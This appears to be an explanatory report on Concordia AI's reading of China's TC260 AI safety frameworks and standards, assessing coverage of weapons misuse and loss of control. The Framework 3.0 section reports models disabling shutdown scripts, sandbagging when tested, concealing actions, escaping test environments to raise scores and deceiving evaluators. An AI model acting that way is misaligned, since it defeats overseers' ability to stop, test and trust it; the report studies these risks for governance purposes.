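# Concordia AI's analysis of TC260 standards and catastrophic AI risk in China

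## Concordia AI, TC260 and the documents TC260 issues

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on the safety and governance of advanced AI. It regularly writes about National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts many of China's AI safety standards. Concordia's staff summarise TC260's documents in English and judge how well those documents cover catastrophic risks, chiefly the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction and people losing control of an AI system. After its first report on the state of AI safety in China, Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution.

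### Concordia and its publications

Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he moved into AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a biography for the Singapore Conference on AI. He is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and its page on him, GovAI's *Brian Tse*, calls the organisation Concordia Consulting and credits him with the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter. Kwan Yee Ng oversees Concordia's international work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists her as a contributor. The event page *AI Governance in Singapore* lists Concordia offices in Beijing and Singapore.

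Concordia described its finances in May 2024, on one of the last slides of its report *The State of AI Safety in China*. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) wrote that no government or political group funds the organisation, and that it had taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They disclosed the fees as a potential conflict of interest without naming the companies, and said that no financial engagement with these companies related to the report.

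That report was the second in a series. The first came out in October 2023, just before the UK AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Tse shared it with other attendees. It listed 13 Chinese research groups working on AI safety, which the second report cut to 11 by using stricter criteria. The second report, dated 14 May 2024, has 107 slides on technical research, international and domestic governance, company practice, expert opinion and public opinion. Another edition followed in 2025, and Concordia announced the 2026 edition on 14 July, together with an interactive website. The first two editions covered TC260 only briefly, with three pages in 2023 and one slide in 2024.

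The newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covers TC260 at greater length. In 2024 Concordia described it as fortnightly, with over 700 subscribers in AI companies, governments, think tanks and the press. It reached issue 31 on 29 October 2026, according to its archive. Its format has changed since issue 17, from October 2024, when most developments got one paragraph that mixed fact with opinion. The paragraph on TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework goes straight from the committee's list of risks to Concordia's opinion that the technical measures largely fail to address the most serious ones.

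Later issues of *AI Safety in China* divide each item under three headings: background (who acted and when), content (what is in the document) and implications (Concordia's interpretation). This helps readers distinguish TC260's words from Concordia's, but the division is not strict. In issue 26, from spring 2026, the "content" section includes the editors' guess that a new TC260 working group might soon revise the committee's plan of standards.

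### What the words cover

Concordia uses "frontier AI risk" as an umbrella term for severe risk from the most capable general-purpose models and from narrower systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. In CBRN misuse, a person who intends harm uses AI to help make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the model supplies knowledge or skill that the person lacked. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This can happen even if no user intends harm.

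The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), is an ordinary word with a broader meaning, so counting its uses would include irrelevant passages and miss relevant ones. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it appears in the heading of a principle about keeping AI under human control, but also in a passage on warehouse and production-line robots, where it describes a single machine going wrong. The same document has a box on models that refused a user's order to shut down and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. This is close to what Concordia means by loss of control, but TC260 calls it "unexpected autonomous behaviour" there.

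安全 (*anquan*) is harder to translate, because it means both safety and security. According to Zhou, Ng and Tse, English-speaking researchers use "safety" for protection against broad harm from AI systems, through accidents or misuse, and "security" for protection of the systems themselves against attack. Their report leaves out most security issues in this sense, including the theft of model weights (a model's trained parameters), and uses "safety/security" where the Chinese could mean either. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding also uses "safety/security", for example in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

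Other sources choose either "safety" or "security". TC260 uses "AI Safety Governance Framework" on its own English title page. When the first version appeared, Xinhua, the state news agency, called it a "security governance framework" in *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, used roughly the same name. A newcomer who saw both names might think they referred to two different documents.

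The choice of word also affects what readers expect a document to cover. *Anquan* includes things that few English speakers would call AI safety. In Framework 3.0, for example, TC260 lists foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips as an *anquan* risk. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated a draft standard on training data as *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, and warned in an opening note that the drafters' notion of safety and security includes censoring content critical of Communist Party rule. So when Concordia reports a new "AI safety standard", readers can tell little from the title about whether it covers weapons or runaway systems. Concordia also uses both words. Its newsletter translates six priorities that TC260 set for 2026, using "security" in four and "safety" in two, presumably for the same Chinese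 word.

### TC260 and the Cyberspace Administration

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the state body in charge of national standards. Xinhua reports that SAC formed the committee, whose official English name ends in "of SAC". But Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, place it under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator.

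Both descriptions are partly right. The Standardization Administration is TC260's formal parent, but the CAC steers its work on AI. TC260 writes in the preface to Framework 3.0 that it brought together specialist institutions, research institutes and companies to draft the text under the CAC's guidance, and SESEC records that the CAC endorsed the first version. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a post on the blog Geopolitechs, argues that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules on AI and maintains its influence through TC260 and the yearly revisions of the Framework. This is one observer's reading, though it fits the preface. If it is right, the Framework is decent evidence of the regulator's concerns but much weaker evidence of what it will require.

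Until 2026, a TC260 group for emerging technologies handled most of the committee's AI work, alongside fields such as quantum computing. On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced WG9, a working group solely for AI safety. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. The four vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Concordia's editors took the creation of WG9 as a sign that AI safety was becoming a higher priority for the committee. They may be right, but the six priorities that TC260 published on 4 April include AI agents, companion-like services and personal data, and do not mention CBRN misuse or loss of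 control.

### Six kinds of document

TC260's work comes out in documents of very unequal weight. From the strongest in legal force to the weakest:

1. Mandatory national standard (its number begins with GB). China's Standardization Law obliges companies to comply.
2. Recommended national standard (GB/T). The state encourages companies to adopt it and, as far as that law goes, leaves them the choice.
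3. Technical document. TC260 issues this itself, sometimes as a forerunner of a national standard. Its security requirements for generative AI services, from February 2024, are the example that matters most.
4. Practice guide. This is advice on a particular task, such as responding to AI emergencies, the subject of a September 2025 guide that issue 23 of *AI Safety in China* covers, or installing and removing the AI agent OpenClaw safely, the subject of a draft in early 2026.
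5. Framework. TC260 uses it to sort risks into classes and to suggest measures against each, and nobody has to follow them.
6. Research report. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes one, a 90-page study of autonomous agents.

The order of the last four is a judgment, since none of them binds anyone by itself. Legal force is also a poor guide to influence. The Framework is near the bottom of the list, but TC260 drew up its AI Safety Standards System, a plan of the standards it intends to write, to put the 2024 Framework into practice. A risk included in the Framework could therefore later enter a more authoritative document.

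Concordia has sometimes misstated the rank of TC260 documents. In May 2024 Zhou, Ng and Tse called the February technical document China's "first national standard on generative AI security". Later that year, in the conference talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng correctly described it as a technical document that the committee was still turning into a voluntary national standard, "one that is more authoritative". Issue 26 makes a smaller error when it states that TC260 published the Standards System in January 2025. According to SESEC, the committee released a draft that month, with comments open until 21 February. Both errors are minor, but they make the texts sound more settled than they were, and readers need to know a TC260 document's rank to understand its significance.

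### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Ng also explains in the talk why companies pay attention to TC260 documents that aren't legally binding. The CAC's interim measures on generative AI, issued in July 2023, are binding. They require a company to register a chatbot or similar service with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. To register, the company must assess the service's safety itself and submit the results. The measures don't specify what a good assessment involves, but TC260's February 2024 document does. According to Ng, the self-assessments "largely follow" that document, including its numerical pass marks for training data and model answers. A company could in principle use another method, but it would have to persuade the regulator that the method was as good before it could launch. Companies had registered at least 117 generative AI products by March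 2024.

Ng saw this as an existing way to address frontier risks. If regulators began to worry that models could help people develop biological weapons, they could ask developers to add a test for this to the self-assessment without needing a new law. This seems right, if incomplete, and it is a large part of why Concordia studies TC260's drafts so closely.

Registration, however, enforces only what TC260 requires. In the 2024 document, the committee told providers to watch for long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of them, so a company could register without having checked. The measures also apply only to services for the public in mainland China, and do not cover a model that a developer trains and uses solely inside its own laboratory. This leaves a gap for loss of control, since a system could escape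 its developer's control before any launch.

### Concordia's position as a source

Concordia takes part in the field it describes, advising on AI policy in China and testing models through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. By 2024 it had a seat as deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. It often works with the people it writes about. For example, Zhou Bowen, the chair of WG9, spoke at the forum Concordia held in Shanghai in July 2026. No evidence has turned up that Concordia helped draft any TC260 document.

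Each of these roles gives Concordia AI knowledge that outsiders lack, but also an incentive that could bias its analysis. An adviser depends on goodwill and may soften criticism to keep it. Concordia AI's consulting clients may have to meet the standards it reviews. It also tests models for frontier risks, and demand for that work would presumably grow if TC260 required such tests, so it has an interest in calling for them, though those calls may still be sound.

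Concordia also has an audience abroad. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a Politico story about a Concordia delegation that briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco in October 2026. American researchers wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies and researchers take the risks, and whether China would slow down if the United States did. Concordia exists partly to promote cooperation between the two sides, and answering "quite seriously" serves that purpose better than a less reassuring answer would.

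However, Concordia AI has openly criticised its contacts' work, which suggests that it is not trying to flatter them. Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote in 2024 that TC260's document had "no concrete measures" for the long-term risks it mentioned. Issue 26 pointed out that the evaluation results CAICT published in 2025 covered less than CAICT's 2024 framework.

Other analysts offer a partial check on Concordia's claims, but the field is small and its members have ties to one another. Sheehan and Singer, for example, write for the Carnegie Endowment, which co-hosted a workshop with Concordia in Munich in early 2026. The Chinese text, where it is public, is a better check. If Concordia writes that TC260 sets no test for a given risk, anyone who reads Chinese can quickly confirm it. Concordia's remarks about what a document "signals" are harder to test, so readers have more reason to consider their source.

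## What Concordia finds in TC260's three safety frameworks

TC260 has issued a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Concordia's judgment of the first version rests on the difference between listing a risk and proposing a measure that would reduce it. For both CBRN misuse and loss of control, it helps to ask separately whether TC260 names the risk and whether it proposes a measure aimed specifically at that risk. A general call for more research may help with both, but it doesn't specify what developers should do about either.

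### Framework 1.0 (September 2024)

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in Chinese and English on 9 September 2024. The committee lists weapons among the risks of using AI in the real world. It warns that AI could greatly lower the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This list matches CBRN except that it has missiles in place of radiological weapons. The entry also covers cyber weapons that find and exploit security flaws automatically.

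Loss of control is the last of the ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. TC260 says AI systems might in the future acquire outside resources on their own, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. TC260 therefore named both risks from the start.

Concordia gave this version one paragraph in issue 17 of its newsletter, AI Safety in China. In the key takeaways, Concordia credited TC260 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". In the paragraph itself, it wrote that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks". The statements are compatible because the first is about the list of risks and the second is about the measures, but anyone who read only the takeaways would get too favourable an impression. Concordia's only examples of misuse were biological weapons and cyberattacks,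 which slightly understates how much the entry covers.

Concordia's verdict fits loss of control better than weapons misuse, because TC260 proposes two specific measures against misuse. It says developers should strictly select training data to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also says they should get better at tracing how people use AI systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers could do this by monitoring for suspicious requests. But tracing would do little about open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do. Neither measure helps developers find out before release whether a model has enough knowledge to be dangerous.

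On loss of control, TC260 asks for effective emergency controls on AI systems in key sectors such as government, critical infrastructure and public safety. These would be useful if an AI system in a power grid went wrong, but they are general precautions. They don't address a system that copies itself or resists correction, the risk described in the entry on loss of control.

Concordia did credit TC260 for broader proposals. AI Safety in China noted TC260's calls for research on explainability (understanding why a model produces a given output), for tracking and sharing information about safety incidents, and for international cooperation on standards. Explainability research could eventually help people detect a deceptive model, but in 2024 it was far from producing a safeguard that a company could apply.

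### Four Chinese commentaries on Framework 1.0

Chinese specialists soon published their own readings, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, which covers January to March 2025, summarises four from the journal *China Information Security*. The writers came from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC), a government body that oversees the journal; the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state-backed standards group; Zhongguancun Lab, a national laboratory; and Zhejiang University.

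The Zhongguancun Lab article focused the most on catastrophic AI risks. It called them "unknown unknowns" and described AI as a dual-use technology that could amplify dangers from cyber and biological technology. It quoted warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. It cited the dialogue in Venice, which had ended the day before TC260 published the Framework.

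The CNITSEC researcher pointed to the Framework's provisions on preventing loss of human control, aligning AI with human values and responding to emergencies. This sounds more favorable than Concordia's verdict in issue 17, but the researcher was probably giving TC260 credit for the general emergency controls, while Concordia was looking for measures designed for the risk. Of the other two articles, CESI's is about the standards that would put the Framework into practice, and the Zhejiang professors' is about AI agents and robots.

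Concordia AI concluded that frontier risks "featured prominently across expert commentaries", though going by its own summaries, this is clearly true of two of the four commentaries. Concordia also inferred that international exchanges influence Chinese views of AI risk, even among people who don't attend them. Its evidence is the references to Hinton and the Venice meeting, which in Concordia's account come from a single article. The inference is plausible, but four commentaries are a small sample, and a journal under a government body is an unlikely place to find strong criticism of a government-backed document.

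### Framework 2.0 (September 2025)

TC260 published the second version on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes it as keeping the first version's overall structure and adding detail to every section. The first version covered inherent and application risks, and the second added "derivative" risks, which are AI's indirect effects on society. Geopolitechs attributes all three classes to the first version, but Concordia correctly counted two.

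Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and 2.0 to an instruction manual. The comparison is fair for the safety guidelines, which grew to more than 30 measures for developing, deploying, running and using AI. Whether it also fits the parts on catastrophic risk depends on the individual measures.

TC260 added a fifth governance principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, a risk that had previously come last in a list of ethical problems. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap", according to China Daily. He argued that the main aim had shifted from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. His commentary appeared on the website of the CAC, which had guided the drafting, so praise was to be expected.

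A new appendix on trustworthy AI also starts with human control. Sheehan and Singer quote its provision for a control system at critical stages, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". They also report a countermeasure that was not in 1.0, "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker cuts a system off when it crosses a set limit, and one-click control lets an operator stop it immediately.

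The shutdown switch is a specific measure against loss of control and an advance on the 2024 framework. It works only if somebody notices the problem in time or has set the right limit in advance, and if the system cannot interfere with the switch. The operator also needs access to every running copy. A developer that has released its model's weights cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

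**CBRN misuse.** Sheehan and Singer regard TC260's new entry as perhaps the most detailed Chinese government acknowledgment that AI training takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. In it, TC260 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. English readers could easily misunderstand "loss of control", which here means dangerous knowledge spreading to the wrong people rather than an AI system escaping its operators.

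TC260 says extremists and terrorists could obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches outside documents and uses what it finds in its answer. One countermeasure, which TC260 had already proposed in version 1.0, is to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training. This suits open-weight models better than tracing end use does, because a user who removes a model's refusals still can't get knowledge from it that it never learned.

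But excluding dangerous material from training data doesn't block the route TC260 describes. A model that wasn't trained on a dangerous paper can still find it in a search and explain it to the user. Someone with an open-weight model could also collect the missing material and train the model on it. Developers would need other safeguards, such as filters on searches and answers, or tests of how much a finished model could help an attacker.

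Sheehan and Singer direct their sharpest criticism at TC260's discussion of open-weight models, which they call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from such models. TC260 warned that defects in an open model could spread to all the systems that others build on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". In response, it proposed assessing more thoroughly how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this "unsatisfying", and they are right, because it addresses only accidental defects, and a criminal who deliberately retrains a model is not spreading a flaw that the developer could have found.

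Concordia similarly finds that in Framework 1.0, TC260 recognised a danger in some detail but proposed a measure that doesn't address it. This gap matters particularly in China, where many leading developers release their models' weights.

TC260 also introduced a scheme that grades risks into five levels. Sheehan and Singer list its three factors as the system's level of intelligence, the nature of its application and the scale of that application. They find the scheme rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and note that TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it.

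The scheme could help with catastrophic risks if regulators tied strict safeguards to the highest level. But none of the three factors directly measures how much a model would help someone build a weapon. For example, a specialised biology model with a few hundred users would rank low on scale even if it could help design a pathogen. Its grade would depend on how much weight regulators gave the other two factors.

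TC260 had already named AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI as risks a year before Framework 2.0. The larger change in 2.0 was in the measures against loss of control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates in 2.0. Sheehan and Singer report that he credited it with bringing existential risks, such as these two, into policy considerations, which overstates how new they were.

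Sheehan and Singer are more cautious about what will follow. The Framework covers nearly thirty risks, and they expect control of political content to remain the main concern of China's binding rules. But they think TC260 wrote mainly for a domestic audience, partly because it released the document at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations the week after. If so, the passages on catastrophic risk are less likely to have been included just to impress other governments. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, cited Framework 2.0 as a sign that AI safety had risen on the Chinese government's agenda, but thought officials were still undecided about it.

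Concordia's own view of 2.0 is harder to establish. Issue 23 of AI Safety in China, from autumn 2025, does not assess it but lists Sheehan and Singer's article as further reading. The editors did review TC260's practice guide for companies on AI emergencies, published on 22 September. Although the Framework had recommended circuit breakers for extreme situations a week earlier, they found nothing in the guide on loss of control, and only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks among the dangerous forms of misuse.

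### Framework 3.0 (September 2026)

TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre among the bodies that helped draft it. The regulator, which guided the drafting, was therefore also close to it.

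In the preface, TC260 says more about loss of control than one might expect. It writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models optimise themselves and improve recursively (each generation of AI helps to build a better one). It then asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what people can foresee and control, and answers only that this calls for attention and vigilance.

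In its opening statement of principles, TC260 also promises to study shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. In the same paragraph, it calls promoting innovation and development the "first priority". Sheehan and Singer observed in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk, and this wording suggests that it still does.

In version 1.0, TC260 treated uncontrollable AI only as a future possibility. In 3.0, it still includes escape from human control among the derivative risks, but it also lists "behaviour deviating from expectations" among the inherent risks of models. It warns that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions.

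The accompanying box cites industry reports of such behaviour, including the models that disabled their shutdown scripts. Some models detected that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and hacked into real systems outside. A second box, in the cybersecurity part, describes further cases of advanced models carrying out multi-step attacks in simulations and getting past the limits of their test environments.

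Systems that behave as these reports describe could disable the circuit breakers and one-click controls in 2.0. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour creates new challenges for controlling a system, interrupting it and trusting the results of safety tests. A model that hides its abilities could pass those tests, which is a particular problem for a regulator that relies on companies' own testing.

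The fifth principle's heading still refers to preventing loss of control, and TC260 now gives agents behaving uncontrollably as its example of a prominent risk. TC260 calls for a system of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times.

Much of this wording comes from Xi Jinping. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American AI safety institute MIRI, quotes a July 2026 speech in which Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". TC260 lists the same four things in the same order and then, like Xi, uses phrases about strengthening the line of security and preventing malicious use. The principle is therefore weak evidence of what the committee's technical experts concluded for themselves. It does show that China's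 top leader backs preventing loss of control, and his support may matter more for future standards.

The principle does not specify who would monitor what, or which warning sign would lead to which response. The agent appendix, which TC260 calls a risk management framework for agentic AI, is likely to provide more practical guidance. It runs to nine pages in the Chinese text, almost twice the length of the appendices on risk grading and trustworthy AI combined. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) also focuses on the document's treatment of agents.

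TC260 had already addressed agents in a research report earlier in the year. Concordia found in AI Safety in China that the report dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It saw "some concern about loss of human control" in two of the report's measures, limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for people to intervene. The agent risks in Framework 3.0 are similar: misuse of permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory.

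Limits on permissions would make many kinds of loss of control less likely, because an agent can't take over a system it can't reach. Companies can also apply these limits now. The limits do less to address the concern in the preface about AI that improves itself, which could arise inside a developer's laboratory among systems that have broad permissions for good reasons.

TC260 also keeps the three factors for grading risks (application scenario, level of intelligence and scale) and says that safeguards should match the grade. It is more direct about open models than Sheehan and Singer found it to be in 2025, stating that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safety mechanisms and that developers cannot repair every copy. It criticises closed models in the same entry because outsiders can hardly audit them.

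It is less clear how 3.0 treats CBRN misuse. TC260 promises in its principles to act quickly on risks to human survival and to prevent malicious use, but neither the preface nor the principles mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It is not yet confirmed whether the committee kept the weapons entry and the training data measure from 2.0. The preface gives much more prominence to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

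Two September 2026 headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* seem relevant to Framework 3.0, but only one refers to it. The other, "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks" (AIxBio means the overlap of AI and biology), is from Brief #28, dated 10 September, four days before TC260 released the Framework. It indicates that Concordia saw the CAC paying attention to both kinds of risk, but it isn't evidence of what 3.0 contains.

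Brief #29, by Gabriel Wagner, followed on 23 September with the headline "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". Concordia AI thus presented Framework 3.0 partly as a clue to China's position in talks with the United States. Its main criticism in 2024 was that the measures lagged behind the risks, and the headline doesn't show whether it still thinks so.

### The three versions compared

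| Version | CBRN misuse: named? | CBRN misuse: specific measure? | Loss of control: named? | Loss of control: specific measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Yes | Yes: keep sensitive weapons data out of training, and trace the end use of AI systems | Yes, as a future risk | No, only general emergency controls |
| 2.0 (2025) | Yes, in more detail | Yes: the measure on training data, as in 1.0 | Yes, also in a governance principle | Yes: circuit breakers and one-click control |
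| 3.0 (2026) | Not in the preface or principles; otherwise unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes, including behaviour already seen in models | In part: a risk management framework for agents, with monitoring and emergency response as general aims |

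## What Concordia finds in the standards companies follow

The Framework is voluntary, so its warnings about weapons and loss of control have little force until they appear in a document that regulators check companies against. The obvious document to examine is the one companies use for the safety self-assessment they must submit before launching a chatbot in China.

### The technical document of February 2024

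TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) has one sentence on catastrophic risk, in the general provisions of Chapter 4. Providers "shall pay close attention" to long-term risks, including AI that deceives, replicates itself, or modifies itself, the use of AI to write malware, and biological and chemical weapons. The sentence does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons.

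TC260 uses "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations, so this sentence is compulsory on paper. But under Chapter 9, on assessment, companies are to assess themselves against every provision in Chapters 5 to 8. For each one, they record "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attach evidence. This self-assessment does not cover Chapter 4, so Concordia was right to find no concrete measures against these risks in *The State of AI Safety in China*.

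TC260 does require tests for 31 other risks, in five groups. It gives most attention to the first two:

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Recommended minimum of test questions per risk | Recommended minimum of filter keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | None set |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | None set |
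| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | None set |

To test a model's answers, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from its question bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. It also asks the model 300 questions it should refuse and 300 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Staff also check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand, and 96% must be clean.

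A company could add a question about nerve agents to this bank, perhaps under terrorism or national security, which are both in the first group. But TC260 doesn't require one, and the refusal test would be a poor fit. It measures whether a chatbot declines to answer, not whether the underlying model knows enough to help. The pass mark is also too low for this purpose. TC260 tells providers to act against a user, for example by suspending the service, when the user enters five illegal prompts in a day. If each request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried five times would succeed at least once about 23% of the time. That failure rate may be tolerable for insults, but not for weapons. No bank of questions would reveal self-replication, because it shows in what a system does with its tools and permissions.

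Concordia's slide on the document has one small mistake. It lists "corpus watermarking" among the main topics, but TC260's rules there are about annotation, which means labelling training data.

### The national standard drops the sentence

TC260 then turned the technical document into a recommended national standard, with the two agencies that issue such standards, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, as its formal authors. The draft for comment, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), came out on 17 May 2024. It replaced the sentence on long-term risks with an overview that gave cybersecurity, data security and personal information as examples of the key issues.

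In her talk later that year, Ng pointed out that the May draft "didn't specify long term risks", but she drew some hope from Framework 1.0, which the same committee had just published. She said it remained to be seen how the final standards would incorporate those concerns.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) mentions neither weapons of mass destruction nor loss of control, although the agencies issued the final version on 25 April 2025, seven months after Framework 1.0. It took effect on 1 November. The 31 risks and the pass marks stayed the same, but the appendix on how to assess a service grew from four pages in the draft to 25. The drafters also added a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. This is the nearest the standard comes to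 loss of control, though backdoors are usually the work of a person who has tampered with the model.

TC260 has not publicly explained why it removed the sentence. One innocent explanation is that the sentence did not fit the new format. Every provision now has an expected result and a rule for judging it, and "close attention" cannot be graded that way. Another is that the sentence was outside the standard's scope. According to its introduction, the final standard is mainly for services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which have little to do with a model's skill in virology.

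Deleting the sentence removed no safeguard, since no test had ever depended on it. Still, the deletion is evidence against the assumption, encouraged by Concordia's more hopeful passages, that the Framework's concerns are automatically included in standards. The same committee wrote at length about catastrophic risk in a document nobody must follow, but removed the only mention of it from the standard companies use. Regulators could still add a biological weapons test to registration, as Ng also suggested, but the final standard doesn't include one.

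### What happened to the guardrails guide

TC260's plans are more encouraging than its finished standards. In January 2025 it released a draft of its AI Safety Standards System, which Concordia AI described as a map of 24 current and future standards. Concordia found some approved standards and others in development on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, as well as plans for new standards on loss of control, alignment, risk assessment and the safety of agents. The most specific item for loss of control was an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide", but Concordia couldn't tell whether anyone was writing it.

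At about the same time, SESEC counted 16 published TC260 documents on AI and eight in development, which also makes 24. If they are the same 24, every document on the map was already published or in development, and a guide that nobody had started would be additional. This is a guess based on the matching totals, but it is consistent with Concordia's uncertainty.

Fifteen months later, "AI safety guardrails" was one of TC260's six priorities for 2026, according to AI Safety in China. The priority list gives no title, drafter or date for a guardrails standard and, unlike the 2025 plan, doesn't connect guardrails to loss of control. This difference matters because developers use "guardrails" for almost any filter or limit around a model, including one that blocks political topics. A guardrails standard could therefore address only the same 31 risks, with better software. No public draft of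 the guide has turned up, and by spring 2026 TC260 had not updated the Standards System either, although it had issued a new Framework.

TC260's plans cover loss of control but seem to include no standard on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) misuse. Cyberattacks are the only kind of dangerous misuse for which Concordia lists a standard, and SESEC's summary has nothing on CBRN weapons. The draft may have a relevant standard that both summaries missed. The omission would be odd, because an annex matches the standards to the classes of risk in the 2024 Framework, which had a whole entry on these weapons.

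Concordia concluded that the draft "signals intent" to address frontier risks. That is fair for loss of control but too generous for frontier risks in general, which, as Concordia uses the term, include help with biological and chemical weapons.

### The emergency response guide

TC260's September 2025 practice guide on AI emergencies covers what companies do after something has gone wrong. AI Safety in China says in its key takeaways that the guide "only briefly references" frontier risks, but the background paragraph in the same issue says the guide "does not explicitly address" them. According to the issue's closing assessment, the only such references are to AI-driven cyberattacks. One is an example of harmful content, in which an AI system shares hacking or data theft techniques. "Briefly references" is the more accurate wording because Concordia counts cyberattack misuse as a frontier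 risk.

According to Concordia's summary, TC260 sorts incidents into three types:

- content security, when a system produces illegal or harmful material
- data security, such as leaks and poisoned training data
- cyberattacks, such as tampering with a model or knocking it offline

Companies then grade an incident on four levels based on the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss and the harm to society. The top level includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. Companies are expected to have a response team, run drills and monitor their models in real time. When an incident occurs, they are expected to contain the damage, for example by suspending the service or retraining the model, and to report it to regulators if it is significant.

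Suppose a company discovers that its chatbot has been coaching a user through the production of a toxin. The guide would help, since the company could treat the answers as harmful content, suspend the service and notify the authorities. But the grading criteria measure damage. If the user hasn't yet made anything, the business loss is zero and the harm to society is hypothetical, so a very alarming near miss could get a low grade.

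If an AI agent copied itself to a server outside the company, the incident would fit none of the three types well. No outsider would have attacked the model, and the model might not have leaked data or produced illegal text. Suspending the service wouldn't stop the copy.

Concordia saw the guide as groundwork because response teams and reporting channels built for ordinary incidents could later be used for catastrophic ones. This seems right for misuse through a public chatbot, where the same staff would take the same steps. The argument is less convincing for loss of control, which has different warning signs and requires different ways of containing the system.

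### The new working group and its rules for agents

In 2026 most of the activity moved to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and to WG9, TC260's new working group for AI safety. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) is the best account of the group's first meeting, on 31 March. WG9 then had 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. Members discussed eight proposals for new projects and five standards already in development.

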